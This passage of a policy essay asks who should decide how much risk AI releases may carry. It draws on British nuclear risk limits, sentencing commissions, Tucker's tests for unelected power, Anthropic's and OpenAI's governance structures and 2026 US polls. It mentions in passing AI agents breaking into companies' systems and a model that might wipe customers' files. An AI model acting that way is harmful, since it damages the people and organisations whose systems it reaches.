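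The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). In its 1992 revision, the Executive recalls that many experts used to believe risk figures were too difficult for most people to grasp. Some said openly that people only wanted to hear there was no risk, and that discussing it would provoke objections to things that did not really bother them. Shammas would call this scientism. The Executive rejected it, writing that judgements about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risk.

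The Executive distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. We accept a risk if we are prepared to take it more or less as it is. We tolerate one if we live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. This produces three bands of risk. Above an upper limit, the regulator forbids the activity except in extraordinary circumstances. Below a lower limit, it asks for no further improvement. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the gain in safety.

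For workers, the Executive set the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. It based this on roughly the highest risk that any large group of British workers, including coal-face miners and roofers, ordinarily accepted. The limits for the public are stricter. According to Koessler and colleagues, British regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

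To make such numbers easier to understand, the Executive told readers that a pound of sugar contains about a million grains. It also compared yearly risks of death: 1 in 100 from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning. The engineers still did the technical work. They traced how pumps, valves and operators might fail, and concluded that the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a modern station was well below 1 in 100,000 a year.

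The public played a small part in this. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the government had already approved Sizewell B when the Executive published the first version on 4 February 1988, and only 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments by late July. The commission that oversaw the Executive published the comments and told ministers it agreed with its expert advisers that the proposed levels of risk should be tolerable under strict regulation.

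A second public inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely. Its inspector, Michael Barnes, suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. The Executive declined to make this a standard of tolerability, because an operator could change the average by counting more or fewer temporary staff. But his review led it to adopt a tougher benchmark for new stations.

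Publishing the figures gave outsiders something definite to attack, even though officials had proposed them and two dozen comments are too few to represent the public. A public inquiry also made the regulator explain itself and change part of its approach. Reactor safety is at least as hard for a layperson to follow as a test of a chatbot, so the difficulty of the subject can't be what stops AI developers from publishing comparable figures. They could more plausibly object that their estimates are much less reliable. The Executive faced a similar problem with software. Because nobody can test a program on every possible input, it thought one failure per 10,000 demands was the best anyone could justifiably claim. It required a simpler backup system and still published the tolerable level of risk.

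### Research on AI thresholds

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) confirms that AI developers still rely mostly on capability thresholds or loosely worded ones. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise. A company would first decide how likely and how severe a harm it could accept, then work out which capabilities would take a model past that point. It would use those capabilities as its everyday thresholds, because it can measure them more reliably than it can estimate risk. This keeps the convenience of capability thresholds but requires somebody to state the value judgement behind them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to make that judgement, and want a discussion about what society is willing to accept.

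Starr drew a sharper line between measuring a risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. He thought that technologists in a democracy should only do the measuring, and that leaving the decision to experts was a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and Myers West use this argument to accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over decisions about life and death. They are mainly concerned with military uses, but the argument applies to releases too. The line is hard to keep to, though. Starr himself recommended an upper limit for nuclear power, an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person. Experts can recommend a limit without imposing it, and they would be less useful if they never said what limit they thought was sensible.

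A survey of experts also gives limited support to outside limits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 safety measures, including red lines set by a third party that, if crossed, would immediately halt a model's development or release. Between 51 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would effectively reduce the danger. They were judging effectiveness, and could have agreed without believing that developers lack the right to set their own limits. The question also assumed competent regulators and proper enforcement, only about 8 per cent of the respondents came from industry, and a "third party" could be another small group of experts. Still, the survey is some evidence that people who understand the technology do not think its makers need to draw the line themselves.

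Ziosi and colleagues want limits that are more clearly connected to actual harm, and list affected members of the public among those who should help define them. One method they mention is panels that bring together different interests, but how such a panel would turn its views into a probability is largely an open problem.

### "Some bad things"

Companies meanwhile still make the judgement. In October 2026 a podcast interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how his company's view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. Altman replied that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). He would not severely restrict access to prevent every major hack or scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm.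 But he said the world should not accept "the really catastrophic risk".

Part of this is a forecast that the good will greatly exceed the bad, which researchers could in principle check. The rest is value judgement. Altman counts people's control over their own future as a benefit in itself, and he thinks that gains to some people can justify losses to others, such as the victims of scams. He may be right, as most of us accept road deaths so that we can travel. But Altman's knowledge of AI gives him no special authority on these value judgements, and the interviewer was asking about a disagreement between two companies that both have plenty of expertise.

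There is nothing wrong with a chief executive arguing for a view in public, and a plain statement like this is easier to dispute than a table of capabilities. But OpenAI also acts on its view when it releases a model. Altman's line at catastrophe, like California's legal definition, leaves out how small the chance of disaster must be. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's safety framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability for any specific risk. They scored it zero for stating its tolerance in numbers. In the invented example, this would mean giving the thousand deaths but not the 1 in 10,000.

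### Is sentencing any simpler?

Much of sentencing policy is too technical for ordinary people to judge unaided, so the complexity of AI safety does not break the comparison with punishment. Prison may reduce crime by confining offenders or deterring others, and it may increase crime by making it harder for former prisoners to find work. Courts tend to imprison the more dangerous offenders, so comparing their later crimes with those of people given lighter sentences is misleading. In 2014 a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific body, reviewed the research on the huge growth in imprisonment and found its effect on crime highly uncertain. Few voters could evaluate those studies, but, as Loader's argument implies, even a perfect estimate of crimes prevented could not determine how long a burglar should spend in prison.

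AI thresholds have the same structure, which also matches Garland's distinction between moral and instrumental measures. Complexity is a good reason to let specialists test models, estimate probabilities and make most of the close judgments this work requires, but it gives them no special claim to decide which harms count, how much risk the benefits are worth or who should bear it. The critics' premise that technical knowledge can't settle the decision therefore holds for AI as much as for punishment.

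AI safety differs from criminal sentencing in how much evidence there is. Courts pass huge numbers of sentences every year, and researchers can follow what happens to the offenders, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. This makes the risk harder for everyone to estimate, including experts. An engineer with failure rates for thousands of pumps can fairly ask us to defer to her estimate of when the next one will fail. A specialist who has to guess how a new kind of disaster might begin knows more than we do, but has a weaker claim to deference on the exact number. The less the data determine the answer, the more room there is for values to influence it.

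Complexity is a stronger objection to a different part of the criticism, the claim that ordinary citizens with time and information judge about as well as experts. The best evidence for that claim comes from people who were considering a particular offender. Most of us have some sense of how three years in prison differs from five, but hardly anyone can do the same with probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The comparisons with lightning and rock climbing were meant to make such probabilities easier to grasp. Similar comparisons might work for AI, but only after a developer or regulator has published a probability to compare.

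## Who authorised AI developers to decide, and whom do they answer to?

In November 2025 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. According to *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026), he also told Cooper that he was uneasy about a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation.

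Nobody elected the Sentencing Commission or the English guardians either. But the civil servants among the guardians worked for ministers who answered to Parliament, and the academics could change policy only by persuading someone in office. The Commission works under a statute. In 1995 it proposed to punish crack cocaine no more severely than the same amount of powder cocaine, and Congress passed a law rejecting the change. Critics of penal elitism think even this oversight gives the public too little say. No comparable body oversees an American developer's decision to release a model. The developer also competes with other developers and makes money from the release, whereas a Home Office civil servant's salary didn't depend on the level of sentences.

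### Tests for unelected power

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has examined when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power* that expertise is necessary for this but not sufficient. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he explains that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians. If he is right, politicians should listen to developers because they understand their models best, but that understanding is not enough to justify letting developers decide.

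Tucker thinks the best reason to insulate a public body from politics is that it can keep a promise that politicians would be tempted to break. A minister who has promised low inflation may want to cut interest rates before an election, while a central banker whose reputation depends on meeting the inflation target has less reason to. But governments have trouble keeping promises of every kind, so this reason alone would justify handing almost everything to experts.

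Tucker therefore adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. A legislature should delegate only after wide public debate, and only if it can specify the goal, society's preferences are fairly stable and the available tools are likely to work. The expert body must not have to make big choices about society's values or who gains and loses. It should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and be open enough for elected representatives to judge its work and whether the arrangement is still a good idea.

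He wrote these tests for public agencies, so a company unsurprisingly does badly on them. The table shows how Anthropic and three public bodies do on them.

| Test | US Sentencing Commission | Bank of England, on interest rates | Anthropic, on releases | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal that outsiders can monitor | No, several unranked aims | Yes, 2 per cent inflation | No | Partly, several unranked aims |
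| Limits set by elected bodies | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Published reasons | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Political review | Congress can block an amendment | MPs question members, and the Treasury can step in | None in the US before a release | The European Parliament and member states can withdraw some powers |
| Big value choices left to politicians | No | Mostly | No | Partly |

The Bank does best on Tucker's tests, which helps explain why defenders of insulation like to cite its Monetary Policy Committee. The Sentencing Commission does worse than one might expect of a body that Congress created. Congress told it to serve just punishment, deterrence, public protection and rehabilitation, but did not say which mattered most. The first commissioners declined to choose among these aims and started from the sentences judges had already been passing. So by these tests, the critics of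 penal elitism have a point even about an expert body with a proper legal mandate. The Commission's defenders can reply that Congress sets the maximum sentence for each crime and can step in when it dislikes a choice, as it did in 1995.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it is closer to day-to-day politics than the agencies Tucker worries about most. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk, but the European Parliament or the Council, where member governments sit, can object to a change or revoke the power. The Office's weak point is its goal, because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, support innovation and improve the European market without saying how much of one to give up for another. Since companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, officials may approve a level of danger that no elected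 body chose.

Bank supervisors have traditionally insisted that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, which leaves legislatures unable to judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. An AI regulator that saw confidential test results and published only its conclusions would be open to the same objection.

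Tucker's main argument for insulation applies to AI, but it counts against the developers. A developer that has promised to pause faces much the same temptation as a minister before an election, except that it comes from competitors and revenue targets. Anthropic gave up its original commitment to pause because other companies might not stop. The company may have been right to change its mind, but a promise that lasts only until rivals catch up is what Tucker wants insulation to prevent. His argument supports giving the decision to a body that gains nothing from a release. It might also support keeping it from a minister desperate for economic growth, so it favours an independent regulator more than a parliamentary vote on each model.

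### Anthropic after its flotation

According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected" by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

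Anthropic is therefore formally required to consider people who have never used its products. But under Delaware law, which governs the company, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Someone injured with a model's help might be able to sue for the injury, but not for Anthropic's failure to weigh her interests before releasing the model.

Two small groups control the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's own warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the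 outcome" of any vote. (If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the way the public voted. It disappears once fewer than three of them have remained for 90 days.)

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes a plan to shield Anthropic from investor pressure so that it can pursue what it believes is best for humanity. That may well make its products safer, since investors who want quick revenue are unlikely to push for more testing. But shielding a company from its investors does not by itself make it answerable to anyone else.

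Anthropic's trustees are supposed to act as a check on the company. They own no shares in it, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors. One trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve, America's central bank. The President had to nominate him for that job and the Senate had to confirm him, and he regularly testified to Congress. The trust itself appointed him as a trustee. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), quotes the company's rule that trustees elect future trustees. Bernanke has long experience of holding delegated power, but his expertise doesn't make the trust a public body.

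The trust's power over the board also has limits. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), reports that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to an employee vote. Listed companies normally need independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption. Its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, will sit on the committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

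Outsiders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that outside investors can sue only if they have held at least 10 per cent of certain voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, those shares would probably be worth on the order of $100 billion. Still, the public can now read the agreement, which was private when loops wrote about it in early October, because Anthropic published it when it was selling shares.

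The trust has one direct power over releases. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessments and plans are adequate. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This safeguard matters because it covers the argument most likely to lead to a race. Sharma asks who would ensure that managers got this approval before going ahead. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final decision on a release. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

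### OpenAI after the dismissal

OpenAI's board had ample formal power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he returned after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust had prompted the dismissal, not a concern about safety, so nobody knows what would have happened if the board had been trying to stop a dangerous release. But the directors could not uphold their decision against employees and investors whose work and money the company needed. Those people had not been elected either, and many of them had a financial interest in the company's growth.

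In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 per cent of it and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, which gives it more power over individual releases than Anthropic's trustees have.

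California's elected attorney general wrote these terms into an agreement with OpenAI when it restructured. He had the leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and the state supervises charities. This is the nearest thing to public authorisation that either company has. It is limited, because the attorney general settled who may stop a release but not how much risk would be too much, and no official had the same leverage over Anthropic.

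Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks the agreement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly dealt with this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the business's board meetings without a vote.

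### Experts with something to gain

Prison officers know more about prisons than almost anyone, and they have more work when there are more prisoners. In *The Toughest Beat* (2011), the sociologist Joshua Page describes how California's prison officers' union became one of the most powerful political groups in the state. It helped fund the 1994 campaign for the three-strikes law, supported victims' groups that wanted long sentences, and opposed the 2004 attempt to soften the law.

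The officers worked among violent men and may have sincerely believed that those men should stay locked up. But self-interest can influence which dangers people notice and how much evidence they think is enough. This matters most in close cases, such as when the results of a safety test could put a model on either side of a threshold. The employees who decide how to handle that uncertainty may own shares that will be worth more if the model goes on sale.

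Amodei admitted on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and added that its safety work makes this harder. A safety researcher who resigned that month wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma suggests testing whether a company could resist this pressure by having its finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost before the board approves a launch. If the company could not afford the delay, the safety team's right to ask for one would mean little.

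The prison officers could only lobby for the three-strikes law, since legislators and voters had to pass it, but AI developers can lobby over the rules and also make the decisions those rules would govern. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. That is legal and quite normal for a company, but a central bank that paid for one side of an election campaign would cause a scandal. Tucker wants officials with insulated powers to stay out of political disputes beyond their job.

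Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of spreading fear so that regulators would drive out freely downloadable models. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too. All of these people are experts, and their disagreement matches their employers' business interests fairly closely. This supports the critics' premise that experts have biases, and the financial interest is much plainer than anything Shammas found in Norway or Minnesota.

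Profit can also encourage caution. Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and a company whose model wiped its customers' files would lose those customers. But this incentive works best when customers suffer the harm or at least hear about it. If a criminal uses a model to rob people who have never dealt with its maker, the maker's other customers may not complain.

Everyone has interests, including regulators, who may hope for a job in the industry. A sensible response is to have people who do not gain from a release judge the evidence too. Drug companies run most of the trials of their own medicines, but a public agency decides whether a medicine goes on sale, even when no one suspects the company's scientists of dishonesty.

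### Does a company need a mandate?

One could reply to Cooper's question that AI developers, like bakers, don't need to be elected, because people in a free country may sell whatever the law doesn't forbid. Requiring a public mandate for every new product would give officials much control over what people may make, read and buy. Customers who dislike a chatbot can also switch to another, an option prisoners don't have with a sentencing commission. Critics of penal elitism also rely on the premise that the state punishes in everyone's name, but a company acts only in its own. Finally, Congress could restrict AI models at any time, so perhaps its inaction amounts to permission.

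This is a good answer for customers, who agree to use the product, at least if they have some idea of the risks. It is weaker for other people who bear the risk, because they have not agreed to anything. We let companies and individuals endanger strangers in many ways, but usually under rules made by the strangers' representatives. A car maker has to meet legal safety standards, and a driver needs a licence and insurance. "Lawful" in these cases means that a legislature considered the danger to other people and decided what to allow. In other cases it can mean only that the legislature has not acted. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* pointed out in 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. That inaction may reflect a decision to leave companies alone, or it may reflect deadlock.

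Courts also protect strangers, who can sue if they are harmed. For ordinary injuries this may be enough, and the argument from lawful products largely holds. But no company could compensate the families of a million dead, and a lawsuit comes too late for the dead. So the argument fails for the catastrophic risks that safety thresholds mainly address. A critic can still object to a developer's power over these risks because the developer endangers people without their agreement or their representatives', but not because it acts in their name.

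In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to wider and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. He thinks it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and takes up time and money in ways that create injustices. He also warns that it can have moral blind spots and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

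Several of these objections are persuasive about everyday uses of AI. Most people do not want to attend a meeting about how a shop's chatbot handles refunds, and those with free time would dominate such meetings. Whether a new forum would duplicate existing institutions depends on the country. A European who wants a say over dangerous models can already complain to a regulator and an elected parliament, so a new forum might add little. In the United States, a forum on a company's decision to release a model would have hardly anything to duplicate. Himmelreich's conclusion also does not favour leaving that decision with developers. Someone who accepted all five objections could still want a public agency to make it, and could see present arrangements as a failure of the institutions Himmelreich wants to improve.

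In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a middle way between state control and self-regulation. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify that developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Several such bodies could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by being lax. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that a quite different system may be needed after the transition to advanced AI.

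Ball's scheme would improve on the planned Standards Authority in one important respect, because the private bodies would hold their power under a public licence that a legislature had created and could change. The scheme fits less well with Tucker's demand for a clear goal. Ball compares his task to writing a constitution, which sets procedures for solving problems but no particular aim. That makes the scheme flexible, but without an agreed limit on risk, the officials overseeing the private bodies would struggle to tell a good one from a lenient one. Ball says such a system might also decide whether developers should make their most advanced models freely downloadable, a decision he calls partly political. On Tucker's view, elected politicians should keep such decisions for themselves.

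People who are not customers would gain from the scheme if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits does now, but they would lose a legal remedy. The victim of a cyberattack or fraud has often never used the model that the criminal used, and under Ball's plan she could no longer sue a certified developer for its part in the harm. She could still sue the criminal if he were found. A legislature may take away her claim in return for better safety, much as schemes for injured workers replaced many lawsuits with guaranteed payments, but Ball's plan does not include such payments. Congress could add a compensation fund or let people who are not customers keep the right to sue. Joining is voluntary, though, and either change would make it less attractive to developers.

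## What does the public want from AI policy, and does it reach the decisions?

People who want to insulate punishment from politics fear that voters will demand harm to other people, mainly prisoners. Following public opinion on AI would have less obvious victims. Americans mostly tell pollsters that they want developers to slow down and meet safety standards. That would cost developers money, and patients might wait longer for a treatment that AI could have helped find, but those patients belong to the same public that asked for the delay.

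The popular demand to stay ahead of China in AI looks more like the demand for long prison sentences. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 69 per cent of Americans thought staying ahead was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A race between the two countries could also endanger people elsewhere, who have no say in it.

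### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly, while 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Majorities of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) held that view. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half thought it that important for the government to promote innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

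Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults in almost the same week. The best-known result, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that 86 per cent would require developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent would not. A Wall Street Journal poll, cited in Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), found 57 per cent in favour of immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent in favour of a pause. As Austin describes it, the pause covered both AI development and the building of data centres, so people who objected only to a nearby data centre also had a reason to support it.

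Support for caution depends on what people think they would give up for it. Quinnipiac asked about this in several ways. Fox News asked voters to choose between care and speed (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and a Politico poll asked about falling behind other countries (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
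|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Guardrails for AI, with no cost mentioned | 91 per cent called them very or somewhat important |
| Same poll | Independent standards, even if AI slows down | 86 per cent in favour |
| Same poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30 per cent would stop until someone can evaluate safety, and 47 per cent would slow down |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80 per cent chose care |
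| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split |

Unlike Politico's question, the Fox News question let people choose caution without accepting that China might win. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were divided over slowing down. They may not have taken the possibility very seriously, or they may have reasoned, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause, that stopping alone would leave dangerous AI to less careful developers.

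Experts and the public disagree much less about regulation than about whether AI will do any good. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 17 per cent of the public. But 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* also found that both the public and technology experts supported government regulation. These surveys are older than the models of 2026, and most of the experts have no part in deciding on releases. Still, this agreement makes it harder to dismiss the public's wish for regulation as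 ignorance.

Americans agree less about who should regulate AI. Fox News found no consensus, and in its *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Yet in MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 80 per cent supported giving federal authorities the power to block a risky system.

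A bipartisan agency with that power would somewhat resemble the Sentencing Commission. Many Americans therefore seem to want Congress to delegate the decision, which is a form of insulation. They also want experts to have a large role, and do not seem to be asking for a vote on every model. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that people would like policy debates to focus 57 per cent on science and 42 per cent on the public's values.

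### How firm are these opinions?

Few people vote based on their opinions about AI. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that AI came last among 13 issues that mattered to voters in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Yet respondents across parties agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI and that Silicon Valley billionaires should not. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and mentioning billionaires probably made that answer more likely. But people can sincerely hold opinions that don't decide their votes. Most want safe aircraft, for example, though hardly anyone chooses a senator for her views on aircraft certification.

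Some survey questions lead people towards an answer. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey*, the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be dangerous, giving nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples, and 63 per cent said yes. The next question listed was whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before release. The answers to a later survey partly measure what Democrats think of Donald Trump, because Demand Progress (2025) told them that he and some Republicans were behind a bill to stop states from regulating AI, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it.

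Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67 per cent supported a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, but the question opened with "Some experts have proposed", which may have encouraged agreement. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. It is hard to see why anyone would oppose one, and whether engineers can guarantee it is a technical question.

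AP-NORC and Quinnipiac found much the same with plainer questions, so leading questions cannot explain the whole pattern. In a survey described in the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents heard the argument that regulation would harm innovation and found some merit in it, but majorities in both parties still backed five proposals for regulating AI.

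People do not know much about the subject, though. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults how much they had heard about AI, 22 per cent answered "a little" or "nothing at all". Opinion also changes. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes cooled this year after improving for two years, especially among young adults. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres falls if companies promise to pay the related electricity costs. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March and found that 57 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, but slightly more were optimistic about its future (44 per cent) than pessimistic (41 per cent). People can be optimistic about AI and still want it to develop more slowly.

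The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophe and others headlines about AI's immediate harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which they worried about more than catastrophe throughout. So campaigners who warn of extinction don't seem to distract people from other concerns. The experiments also show that a few headlines can change people's fears, at least immediately after reading, so some of the alarm in the autumn polls may reflect the summer's news about AI agents breaking into companies' systems.

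Worry does not necessarily lead to action either. In a 2026 randomised trial, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, and reading about environmental damage did the most. Anger, which also drives the demand for harsh criminal sentences, was the only emotion that predicted action.

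Critics of penal elitism who distrust general polls about sentencing should be equally careful with Quinnipiac's 86 per cent figure on "independent safety standards". That phrase is just as general, and respondents may be thinking of whatever frightened them most recently.

### A public more cautious than its government

Austin concludes from the polls that a handful of officials have substituted their own preferences for the will of the people. If so, the usual justification for insulation does not apply. A sentencing board can protect an unpopular minority from a majority that bears little of the burden of harsh sentences. Insulating model-release decisions protects companies that profit from taking a risk, while the people who would prefer them to take less of it must also bear it. The public also has little trust in these companies. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust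 in the leaders of AI companies. In the 2026 Verasight survey, 43 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

But the companies sometimes favour slowing down. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of frontier developers called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Amodei promised to slow work on the most advanced models. According to Austin, Trump warned that any developer attempting a slowdown could face prosecution and regulatory penalties. Trump's stated reason is that China would gain an advantage. Many of his voters share that concern, but 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI.

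This is nearly the reverse of Lacey's contest between parties, in which politicians promise severity because they expect voters to reward it. Here an elected president wanted more speed than most of the public did. Moving the decision from companies to elected politicians would therefore not have guaranteed more caution in 2026. Voters could have blamed those politicians, but they might not have done so because AI was so low on their list of concerns.

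We also cannot infer how much risk people would accept from their wish for more caution. Two people who want AI to slow down could give the same answer to a question about pace, even if one would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and the other would refuse a 1 in a million chance.

### The case against public alarm

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how public alarm can lead to bad regulation. People judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. Each person who repeats the alarm makes the example easier to remember, and sceptics keep quiet for fear of looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade, and proposed insulating civil servants better from mass demands for new rules. Their argument is close to Pettit's about outrage. With AI, people hear about a company hacked by an AI agent but can't identify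 a patient who died because a useful model came out a year late.

Their argument is strongest where scientists know that a risk is small and the public refuses to believe it. Specialists disagree about the size of the risk from frontier AI, so an official who ignored public alarm could not be sure that the public was wrong. Investors and politicians can also create a cascade of enthusiasm by repeating one another's optimism.

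The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make concern about AI's dangers respectable with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By 2023 he also worried that this concern could go too far. He told the website UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and compared public concern to a wrecking ball that nobody can steer precisely. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further that year in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the reaction to AI a moral panic and said self-interested companies would exploit it to get rules that kept out competitors. Bostrom's worry is more persuasive because he also takes the danger seriously, while Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI.

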